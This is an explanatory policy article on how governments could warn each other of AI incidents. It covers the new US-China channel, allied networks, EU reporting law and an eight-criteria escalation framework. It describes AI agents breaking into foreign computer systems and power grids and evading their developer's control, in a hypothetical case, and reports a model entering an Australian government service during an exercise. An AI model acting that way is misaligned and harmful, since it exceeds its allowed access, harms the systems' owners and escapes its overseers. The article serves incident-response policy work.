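# Layered AI alert systems: combining bilateral links, allied networks and a universal duty to notify

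## What a layered alert system is

A layered AI alert system combines three ways for governments to warn one another of serious AI incidents: direct lines between pairs of states, networks of allied states, and a duty on every state to inform all the others. An AI alert is a message from one government or official body to another that a serious AI incident has happened, is happening or is likely. No group of states has built a complete system. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. No treaty yet obliges governments to report such incidents to all other states.

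Suppose a company in state A runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision, and the agent breaks into computer systems in states B, C and D. The company's engineers can see in their logs what the agent did, but A's government knows nothing until someone tells it. A hospital in B has noticed an intruder and suspects a criminal gang. Nobody in C has noticed anything. The agent also got into part of D's electricity grid. Because the traffic came from A, a rival state, D's officials are wondering whether an attack has begun.

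The case is plausible. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, The Straits Times reported. The newspaper also cited the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how the United States and China would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if a similar incident involved them both.

Only A's government can order the company to stop the agent, so the company has to call A first. D needs to hear from A next, because D may be preparing to retaliate. B needs technical detail, such as which accounts the agent used and what it copied, and C needs to learn that it is a victim. The agent never reached state E, but E's ministries run the same faulty software, and E could fix the flaw that night if somebody told it. If nobody does, E is an uninformed state, meaning one that an incident could harm,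 or that could act on a warning, and that hears nothing in time.

### The three layers

The most direct way for A to reach D is a bilateral link, a standing channel between two states. The model is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argued for such a link on AI because the two countries lead in frontier AI, and because fewer parties are easier to coordinate and bring fewer competing agendas. The proposed channel is voluntary and carries only technical facts, and the two governments would deal with clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. But one emergency the paper considers is a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries, and a bilateral link would leave most of the victims to find out some other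 way. The paper leaves room for more participants later.

An allied network is a group of states that share alerts among themselves, with membership by invitation or treaty. If A and B belong to one but C does not, B can hear within the hour while C hears nothing. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues think rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries may be the most feasible way to begin. They suggest drawing on groups that already have trust and share intelligence, such as the G7, the EU, ASEAN or the "Five Eyes" partnership of five English-speaking countries.

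A universal duty is an obligation, which any state can take on, to notify every state, either directly or through a central body. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations contain a strict version, which requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) takes that rule as a model for AI events so dangerous that notification should not wait for confirmed harm. In the case of the agent, C and E may belong to no network and have no link to A, and a universal duty would then be their only assured source of warning.

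Governments can use these channels to notify, consult or request help. Notifying means stating facts, as when A tells D that the agent belongs to a private company, which has now switched it off. Consulting means going over the facts together, as when D asks why the agent targeted a power grid and what proof A can offer that no ministry was behind it. Requesting help means asking another government to do something. For example, B might ask A for the logs and for a specialist who can interpret them. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* likewise lists notification procedures and consultation after an incident as separate functions.

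The distinction between notifying, consulting and requesting help matters because each requires different things of a government. Notifying takes an office with a telephone and a duty officer. Consulting takes people on both ends who understand the system in question, and a request for help needs somebody with the authority to grant it. A treaty that obliges states only to notify is therefore the easiest to sign, and also the easiest to satisfy with a message that contains almost no useful information. All three acts are separate from the routine exchange of safety knowledge, which is continuous and runs in many directions. The workshop slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguish that exchange from the formal notification of a particular incident to a designated authority.

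### Three shapes

Suppose all 193 member states of the United Nations want to be able to warn one another. If they set up a separate link between every pair, each state has 192 partners and each link is shared by two states, so they need 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 links. In a hub-and-spoke system, each state instead connects to a hub, a central body that receives alerts and sends them on to members. This needs only 193 links. Adding another state takes one new link to the hub, compared with 193 in the pairwise arrangement.

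Any government can e-mail any other, but two states that want a working alert link also have to agree on what to report and in what words, find a way to check that a message is genuine, and test the line regularly. A small foreign ministry could not do that with 192 other states. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) makes the same point about international bodies in general, arguing that poorer states struggle to take part in all of them when governance is spread over many institutions. A common message format for every pair would reduce the work a good deal, as would a single contact point in each state, staffed at all hours, that sends and receives every alert.

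Pairwise links let A speak to D without an intermediary and decide exactly what to tell it. Losing one link does little damage to the whole, because any of the 191 other states could in principle carry a message between the two that have lost touch. Elmgren and Koh recount two such losses, when calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and again after the 2001 collision of two aircraft near Hainan Island. The drawback is that A must make 192 calls to reach everyone. It can skip some of them or give different accounts to different capitals, and nobody is in a position to notice.

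With a hub, A makes one call and every member gets the same text. But a broken link to the hub cuts off one state completely, and if the hub itself goes down, everyone loses contact. A hub can also fail when its machines are working, because its staff hesitate or a powerful member pressures them. Cihon and colleagues note that a central institution may be easier to capture because lobbyists can focus on one place, whereas a set of parallel institutions collapses only if all of them fail at once. They add that having many channels favours powerful actors, because they have the resources to send people to every forum and smaller ones do not. A second hub would guard against technical failure and bring the total to 386 links, about 2% of the number needed to connect every pair of states directly.

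A layered system takes the remaining shape, a set of nested groups. For example, twelve allied states might have a link between every pair, which makes 66 links. One of the twelve also has a bilateral link to a rival outside the group, and all 193 states connect to a hub. The total is 66 + 1 + 193 = 260 links. If the rivals stop answering each other's calls, the hub gives them another route. If the hub fails, the thirteen states with direct links can still pass warnings along, but the other 180 lose their only channel.

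Even when every link works, an alert that begins between two states reaches the 180 only if somebody forwards it. A nested design therefore needs an onward rule, which sets who must pass an alert to the next layer, when, and in what form. It also needs a hold period, the longest time that an inner group may keep an alert to itself. A Hoover Institution plan (2024) for an international AI security organisation has the same nested outline, with a small defence coalition at the centre, a larger circle of producers and suppliers around it, and service to the wider international community beyond that.

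### The claim for layering, and its rival

Advocates of layering argue that small channels are fast and candid while universal ones are slow but inclusive, so states that run both can get speed and inclusion.

There is some support for the claim that small groups are faster. Cihon and colleagues suggest that informal bodies with a small, like-minded membership may respond more quickly to complex issues, and they cite trade talks that took longer as the number of parties grew. In 1947 nineteen countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to reach 38%. But those figures are for negotiating rules. Once the rules exist, sending a message to 193 contact points takes hardly longer than sending it to one, and a universal channel is slow mainly where several governments must first agree to send the message. Small channels can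 also be very slow. According to Elmgren and Koh, the Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

Candour is harder to measure, but governments are likely to be less candid when an alert goes to more recipients. A government that admits a failure to one counterpart can guess who leaked it if the news gets out. Telling 192 governments is close to publishing, which helps attackers if the alert describes a software flaw that hasn't been fixed.

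Wilkinson and colleagues make a version of the case for combining layers. They expect consensus-driven forums to move too slowly in an emergency, but they value the common language these forums produce, because diplomats can use it on a back-channel during a crisis. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a fuller design. National AI safety institutes, including China's, would commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours of a cross-border harm. Major economies would sign bilateral and multilateral notification agreements in parallel, and a universal agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually follow.

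The article's main example, the sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced in late 2025, fits the proposal badly. Everyone could see those images. Governments responded within days, but they lacked a way to act together, and a faster alert would not have given them one.

The rival claim is that states will use the small channels and neglect the universal one. Once A has calmed D and briefed its allies, it has dealt with the consequences it fears most. Telling everybody else brings embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to states like E that can offer little in return. The governments with the money and expertise to maintain a universal channel also have the best private sources, so they lose least if it decays. If that is right, a layered system is worse than it looks, because the small channels remove the pressure to make the universal one work.

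Cihon and colleagues think a central body will probably have to choose between enforcement power and wide participation. But they also report that some scholars think the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a small US-led group, helped the wider climate effort by getting around a deadlock in the UN talks and winning non-binding commitments from countries outside the Kyoto Protocol's limits. The comparison with AI alerts is loose, because a climate pledge still has some value if it arrives two years late, while an alert that arrives two days late may have none. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, would worry less if a single universal body were neglected. They think only networked and distributed cooperation can keep pace with AI, and they would rather widen the existing networks than consolidate them.

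If layering works as its advocates hope, an alert that starts in a small channel should reach the universal one soon afterwards, with enough detail for recipients to act on. If states neglect the universal channel, its notices will be late, vague or already reported in the press.

### Why the evidence comes from other fields

Experience with AI cannot yet show how the layers connect. The channels are new or not yet operating, and Gomez and colleagues found no earlier work that had tested the criteria for escalating AI incidents on real cases. Most of the evidence therefore comes from warnings about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, software flaws and missile launches, which governments and companies have exchanged for decades. This evidence applies only partly to AI.

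A government may not know what caused an incident. D can see that its grid has failed, but it may be unable to tell for days whether an AI agent, a human hacker or a botched update was responsible. Some harms build up over many small interactions with a chatbot. For these, Gomez and colleagues found that the usual test, whether the harm would have occurred without the AI, can't be answered for any single interaction. A duty to notify that starts only when a government knows that AI was responsible might never start.

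A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn others. Nuclear regulators license the plants they oversee and can send in inspectors. With AI, as Wilkinson and colleagues observe, private companies control most of the information about what systems can do and how they fail. 李 and 赫德林, in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* ("What a US-China AI safety channel must have"), a newspaper commentary of November 2026, point out that no US federal law or regulation expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, though some states have passed reporting laws. Even a company that reports everything may know only part of what happened. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which the developer sees the dangerous event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), but not the damage, which happens on other people's machines.

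The last difference is that an AI incident leaves less physical evidence for other states to detect. Radiation from a damaged reactor drifts across borders, and any state with a detector can measure it. Foreign laboratories can sequence a virus from a traveller, and satellites can pick up the heat of a missile launch. The fullest record of an AI agent's actions is in logs on private servers in A, while B, C and D each see only what happened on their own systems. If A's government keeps quiet, the others have much less evidence to contradict it.

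## The AI alert channels that exist in December 2026

In December 2026, governments have few ways to warn each other about an AI incident. China and the United States are setting up a bilateral line, and the European Union requires its members to exchange incident reports. The other bodies in which governments meet about AI exist for research or discussion and were not designed to carry urgent messages.

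A channel's usefulness in an emergency depends on who belongs to it, what kind of event triggers a message, how soon the message must go out, who staffs each end, and whether recipients may pass the information on. The last of these matters a great deal in a layered system, because a warning can't move from one layer to the next if its recipients have promised to keep it confidential. Governments built some of the arrangements below for military or computer-security emergencies in general, but an AI alert could travel through them.

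| Channel | Members | Trigger | Deadline | Staff | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | China, United States | "AI incidents" (Chinese account) or "SI incidents" (US account); definition not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| US-China military crisis communication | The two defence departments | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
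| International network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | No alert function | None | None for alerts | No rule for alerts |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | G7 states and the EU | "Incidents", with no definition | None | None | No rule |
| EU AI Act | 27 member states, European Commission | A serious incident that a company has reported | "Immediately", from national authority to Commission | National market surveillance authorities, Commission | Under confidentiality rules; regulators outside the EU need an arrangement |
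| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | 27 member states, the EU agency ENISA | A significant cyber incident, above all one that concerns several member states | "Without undue delay" | National response teams and contact points | To affected member states, with the victim's confidentiality protected |
| UN directory of cyber contact points | More than 100 states, by choice | No duty to send anything | None | A diplomatic and a technical contact in each state | No fixed rule |
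| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | No alert function | None | None for alerts | No rule for alerts |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US-China channel came out of trade talks. Economic officials from both countries discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats in New York, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led this first round.

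Each government then published its own account of the agreement between Xi and Donald Trump. The White House wrote in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, which would meet again "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed the agreement a day later, but wrote of an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026" and a channel "for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reprints both passages.

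The US and Chinese sentences about the channel differ by one word. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to adopt his term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference may not matter, but the officials who write the operating rules will still have to choose a term. If they choose "super intelligence", a duty officer could later take the rules to cover only the most advanced models, and decide that they don't apply to an older agent that has shut down a port.

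Bessent was more specific on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the channel would allow each country to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its superintelligence models. EconoTimes covered the event in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Azerbaijani news agency Report carried his statement in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("The US and China are creating a direct line on AI"), citing the official text of the speech.

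Neither September account of the channel includes the words "serious" or "promptly", and neither ties the warnings to a country's own models. If Bessent's sentence becomes the rule, it will work when a company in state A loses control of an agent that gets into state D's electricity grid. A, which is the United States or China, knows the agent is its own and calls. But if A's intelligence service notices an agent built in B attacking D, the rule gives A no reason to call, because the model isn't A's, even though a call might stop D from retaliating against the wrong country. The rule also leaves a gap when a company in A publishes a model for anyone to download and criminals in D run it on their own machines. A made the model, but it has no logs of what the model did and may never learn of the incident.

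Public statements leave out everything else an operator would need. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in them about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. Staffing is at least as hard to settle as definitions. Bessent runs a finance ministry, which has good contacts with banks but few people who can interpret an agent's logs. D's officials would want to reach someone who could order the company to act and could also speak for the armed forces. Neither government has published anything that shows whether the Treasury would answer the call or pass it to another department.

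The November meetings produced several promises about AI but no rules for the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they pledged greater cooperation on AI. They also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA published its analysis, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

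Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day, Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. Both remarks concern how each country should run its own AI, and neither would require a government to tell the other about an accident.

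UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, with preparations again handled through the trade consultations. The channel had no published operating rules in early December. The two presidents can next take it up at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump expects to meet Xi one-on-one, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026).

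### A proposal for a standing dialogue

Some commentators want the dialogue to take on more subjects. Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), that the dialogue turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, instead want a body with a narrower scope, called the US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue.

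Their dialogue would have four functions. Officials would develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents. They would routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules. They would set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident, and afterwards they would consult each other and review what happened. Each function makes the others easier. Neither side can know when to notify the other until both agree on what counts as an incident, and a review after a badly handled alert can show that a definition was too narrow. In September the governments announced the notification channel before they had published any shared definitions, so officials have to design the channel and write the definitions at the same time.

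Each government would appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group, which would run the dialogue and have subgroups for particular subjects. Godek and Elmgren want these subgroups to include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists on both the military and civilian sides. Company engineers belong there because they are the most likely to have seen the incident first. For military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous aircraft that strays across a boundary, the two governments would adapt their existing defence channels.

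The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in 1998. Under it, officers from both sides meet regularly to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft and how to keep those encounters safe. The agreement doesn't include an emergency line. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part.

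The agreement's history only partly supports that lesson. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry cancelled the meetings under the agreement, along with other military talks. They resumed in 2024. So a narrow technical dialogue can resume after a political crisis. That is much less useful for an alert channel, because each government is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack during the months when the two aren't speaking.

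### The record of US-China crisis lines

Beijing also suspended the hotline between the two countries that August, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of a report in the South China Morning Post. The two governments agreed to reopen it in November 2023, fifteen months later, and have used it little since. China cut contact to protest about Taiwan, not because of a fault in the line or a dispute about how to use it. It did so while its forces were exercising around the island, when the risk of a collision was higher than usual.

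When the calls of 1999 and 2001 went unanswered, the equipment was again available and one government chose not to talk. Neither better technology nor a clearer definition of an incident would have helped. A rule that the two sides keep a technical channel open whatever else they suspend might help, but the published accounts of the AI channel contain no such promise.

The link to trade talks could make the AI channel more vulnerable. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the officials who would break off trade talks if it collapses are also preparing the AI dialogue. Trade arguably gives both governments a strong reason to keep meeting, and nobody has threatened to suspend the AI talks, but the channel would be safer if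 a separate office ran it.

Military contacts have started to recover. In October 2025 the American and Chinese defence ministers agreed in Malaysia to set up military communication channels. In August 2026 the American commander in the Pacific and the commander of China's Eastern Theatre held talks in Canada, the first such meeting in two years. At the September summit the two governments agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said they would complete a memorandum on the subject.

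A working group on crisis communication and crisis prevention first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by a principal director from the Pentagon's policy office and a deputy director from the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. The Pentagon said the two sides had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but UA.News reported that the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Neither government has explained how this military track will relate to the AI channel. If an AI agent gets into a power grid, officials who treat it as a technical fault and officers who treat it as an attack may therefore be talking to different people on the other side.

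Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The record supports this, since a government that has hardly used a line in quiet times has little reason to trust it when something goes wrong. Regular test calls cost almost nothing and would at least show each side that someone is on the other end.

### Allied networks

The main group of allied states that works on AI safety has no alert function. Nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members have run joint tests of AI models. In their founding mission statement they committed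 to research, testing, common guidance and including countries at different levels of development, but not to warning one another about incidents.

The network could still be useful in an emergency, because its members employ people who can work out what a model did. Those people could help governments consult after an alert had arrived by some other route. An institute might also have something to warn about before any harm occurs, for instance if it finds in testing that an unreleased model can hack into power stations. But the British and American institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and would probably need a company's consent before telling the other members. If an institute shared results without asking, companies could stop giving it access.

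The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, has dealt with AI incidents mainly through companies. Its 2023 code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to work towards sharing information about incidents with one another and with governments. The code is voluntary, sets no deadline and names no office to receive reports. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has collected and published companies' own descriptions of how they follow the code. This helps governments compare practices, but it is not a channel for urgent warnings. The G7 governments share information directly through their Rapid Response Mechanism, set up in 2018 to counter foreign threats to democracy. Its purpose would cover a foreign campaign of AI-made disinformation before an election, but not an AI agent that had escaped a company's control.

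The EU is the only group whose members have a legal duty to pass on reports of AI incidents. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must report such an incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. That authority must then immediately notify the European Commission, which acts as the hub, through the EU's existing system for warnings about dangerous products. The rule has had little effect so far, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply. Companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office under a separate duty.

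For the runaway agent, an older channel would probably work sooner. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must report significant incidents to a national response team or authority. If an incident concerns other member states, the country that received the report must inform them and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, without undue delay. If B and C are both EU members, the hospital in B reports an intruder, and B's response team finds traces of the same intruder in C, then B must tell C. Nobody has to know that an AI agent was responsible, which avoids one of the main difficulties with rules that apply only when AI is the cause.

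But in this example the warning comes from the victims, who can't see the company's logs, and C hears only after someone in B notices something. A's government could have warned both countries before either found the intruder, but if A is outside the EU, neither law gives its government any reason to do so.

### The absence of a universal duty

No treaty or UN decision obliges a state to tell all the others about an AI incident, though some older agreements would cover particular cases. The International Health Regulations apply to unusual outbreaks whatever their origin, so a government would have to report an outbreak of a pathogen designed with an AI system's help. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents would likewise require a report if faulty AI software caused a release of radiation that could cross a border. These duties depend on the kind of harm, so if an AI agent copied hospital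 records or switched off a power grid, its home government could stay silent without breaking either agreement.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, provides a place to discuss incident reporting. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and negotiators can later use the summary to see which ideas have support and borrow its wording. The summary is not binding, so even unanimous support for incident reporting would not oblige any government to report an incident.

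Pressure for international action grew in the autumn, with a leaders' call on 21 September, a Security Council meeting on 23 September and a scientists' letter on 13 October. The call and the letter have no legal force. The Security Council could in principle create a universal duty to notify without a treaty, because the UN Charter obliges all members to carry out its decisions. It did something comparable in 2004, when it required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It has taken no such decision on AI, and any of its five permanent members, including China and the United States, could block one.

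VOA reported that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That objection doesn't strictly apply to a duty to notify, which would place obligations on governments and needn't restrict what companies build. But given his position, he is unlikely to propose a universal treaty. He is more likely to start with an exchange of warnings with one rival, which he has already accepted.

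The closest thing to a universal channel is the global directory of contacts for computer-security incidents, which UN members launched in 2024. More than 100 states have since named a diplomat and a technical official whom others can reach. An official in A who wanted to warn D about the agent could look up the right person, but the directory is voluntary and A would have no obligation to call.

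### Links between the channels

No published rule requires a government to pass an AI warning from one of these channels to another. The accounts of the US-China agreement mention no third country. The institutes' network carries no alerts, and EU law governs what member states tell one another and the Commission.

The channels have members in common, but only the United States takes part in all three of the US-China channel, the institutes' network and the G7. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese AI agent was loose in European hospitals, American officials would have to decide for themselves whether to tell Paris. Neither account of the September agreement forbids or requires it. Beijing may therefore say less, because it can't be sure that its admission will stay in Washington, and Paris can't be sure of hearing anything. Intelligence services usually follow originator control, which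 means that a recipient needs the sender's consent to pass information on. If the two governments adopt it, American officials will need China's permission to warn France.

China belongs to neither the network nor the G7, so a warning that began among American allies could reach Beijing officially only if one of them chose to contact the Chinese government, through the new channel or an ordinary embassy.

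The EU has gone furthest towards a connection. The AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and the member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally and a founding member of the institutes' network, but it belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU and has no part in the US-China channel. None of the AI channels that governments have built would have required the United States to tell Australia about the incident.

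## Deciding which incidents each layer carries

A duty to warn other governments only works if officials can tell which incidents it covers and whom to call. To decide whom to call, they can ask who could mistake the incident for an attack, who can help contain it, and whom it could harm.

A false belief that an attack is under way is most dangerous in a state that can retaliate. Most governments have only one or two rivals that can, so a bilateral link can usually carry the warning that an incident is not a deliberate attack. After OpenAI's model got into Australian government servers, Alpert wrote in *US v China* that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions without a political decision behind them. In the case of the agent in D's power grid, only A knows that there was no political decision, and D has to hear this before it chooses a response.

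The states that can help contain an incident have engineers who understand the system, or legal power over the companies whose servers the agent is using. They need logs and details of unfixed software flaws, which A would rather share with allies, so an allied network suits this message. But if copies of the agent are running on rented servers in D, A's rival, only D can order the hosting company to shut them down, so A has to ask D for help over the bilateral link.

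The states that an incident could harm are the hardest to list. A doesn't know which foreign ministries run the flawed software, so it has no reason to call E in particular. It has to tell every state, which requires a universal duty to notify.

The runaway agent needs all three layers, because D might retaliate, B can help trace the agent and E has the same flaw. Many incidents need only one. If a hospital scheduling system sold in two friendly countries starts to mix up patients, nobody will suspect an attack, and a call between the two health ministries is enough. The layers an incident needs can also change within hours. If engineers trace the fault to a model inside thousands of other products, A has many more states to tell.

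### Eight criteria for escalation

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding whether an incident deserves a warning. The framework draws on the EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a 2025 Californian law on the most powerful models (SB 53), and incident rules from fields such as nuclear safety, aviation and finance. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalation" calls for joint international action. An "alert", which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, passes on information or brings in expert support. "No action" leaves the matter to national authorities.

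1. **Cause.** The assessor decides whether AI was a causal factor, and allows for how confident anyone can be about that. If AI played no part, the process stops.
2. **Scope.** Some domains, such as military use, fall outside the framework.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Three events lead straight to escalation. An AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has copied the weights of a model that would be a significant help to people who want to misuse it; or a system has evaded its developer's control.
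4. **Single event or pattern.** The assessor checks whether the incident belongs with others that share a root cause and happened within a set period. If so, the assessor judges the whole group together.
5. **Severity.** The assessor rates the harm on a five-level scale and escalates if it crosses the threshold.
6. **Spread.** A less severe incident still qualifies if stopping it takes action in another country. Much depends on whether the harm is spreading faster than anyone can contain it.
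7. **Permanent damage.** Harm that has stopped spreading can still affect other countries if nobody can undo it. One example is a permanently corrupted set of financial data on which foreign systems depend.
8. **Near misses.** If no harm occurred but the event exposed a weakness that other developers or countries may share, the assessor sends an alert.

The agent in D's grid meets one of the immediate triggers because it has evaded its developer's control. No one has to confirm a power outage first. Gomez and colleagues want such triggers because the company that notices the danger often can't see the damage, so a warning that depended on confirmed harm would come too late.

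A further argument for caution comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action may cause permanent damage and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to act differently later has a value of its own. An assessor who can't yet tell whether a harm is reversible should therefore rate it as severe, and lower the rating if better information justifies it.

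The framework leaves the threshold values open so that governments with different tolerances for risk can use the same steps. This makes it easier to adopt, but it also means that two governments can apply all eight criteria to the same facts and disagree about whether to call.

### The test on ten incidents

The team tried the framework on ten documented incidents and on altered versions of them to find where its thresholds work and where they miss things. For each, they worked out at which step the framework would have triggered escalation and what evidence officials would have had at different times. The results are weak evidence of how often AI incidents in general need an international response, because the team chose cases to cover different risks and to include awkward ones. A desk exercise also can't show whether an earlier warning would have reduced the harm.

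An incident leads to no action if AI didn't contribute to it, if it falls outside the scope, or if it meets none of the later criteria. This is the right result for most incidents, since one country can deal with them, but it is a mistake when the criteria fail to capture real harm.

Harms that build up slowly are the most likely to be missed. Gomez and colleagues conclude that rules which treat each incident separately are likely to miss large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. One person's distress after months of talking to a chatbot falls below any international threshold, and so does each of ten thousand similar cases. Existing severity scales have no adequate category for these harms, and no practical way to give extra weight to incidents that affect children. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 provides for adding small incidents together.

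The paper proposes grouping incidents by root cause. The incidents in a group might involve the same model or dataset, similar behaviour in different models, or the same adversary. No single developer can see the whole group, so somebody would have to combine data from several companies. Even combined data would have missed the Pravda and Doppelgänger disinformation campaign, which the paper links to Russian military intelligence. The campaign left no signal in any developer's systems, and it took intelligence services, journalists and media auditors to find it.

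Some harms, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, are always present at some level. For these, Gomez and Machado suggest in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments agree on an acceptable baseline and on how large or fast a change should lead to escalation. For example, a regulator that normally receives 40 complaints a week might notify others after two weeks in a row with 80. A regular exchange of statistics would suit this better than a hotline. Agreeing on the baseline will be hard, because few governments want to say publicly how much abuse they regard as normal.

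### The rule for disease outbreaks

Officials under pressure may prefer a shorter test than eight criteria. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations has a two-part rule for when a government must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak.

The first part lists four diseases that governments must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, the national office answers four questions: is the impact on public health serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are "yes", the government must notify within 24 hours of its assessment. Eleven of the 16 possible sets of answers lead to notification. The government doesn't need to confirm the cause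 first, because the rule also covers events merely "associated with" a dangerous disease.

An AI version could use the three immediate triggers of Gomez and colleagues as its list. The questions might be:

- Is the harm serious, or could it soon become serious?
- Is the system's behaviour unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that the harm will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that another state will respond with restrictions or force?

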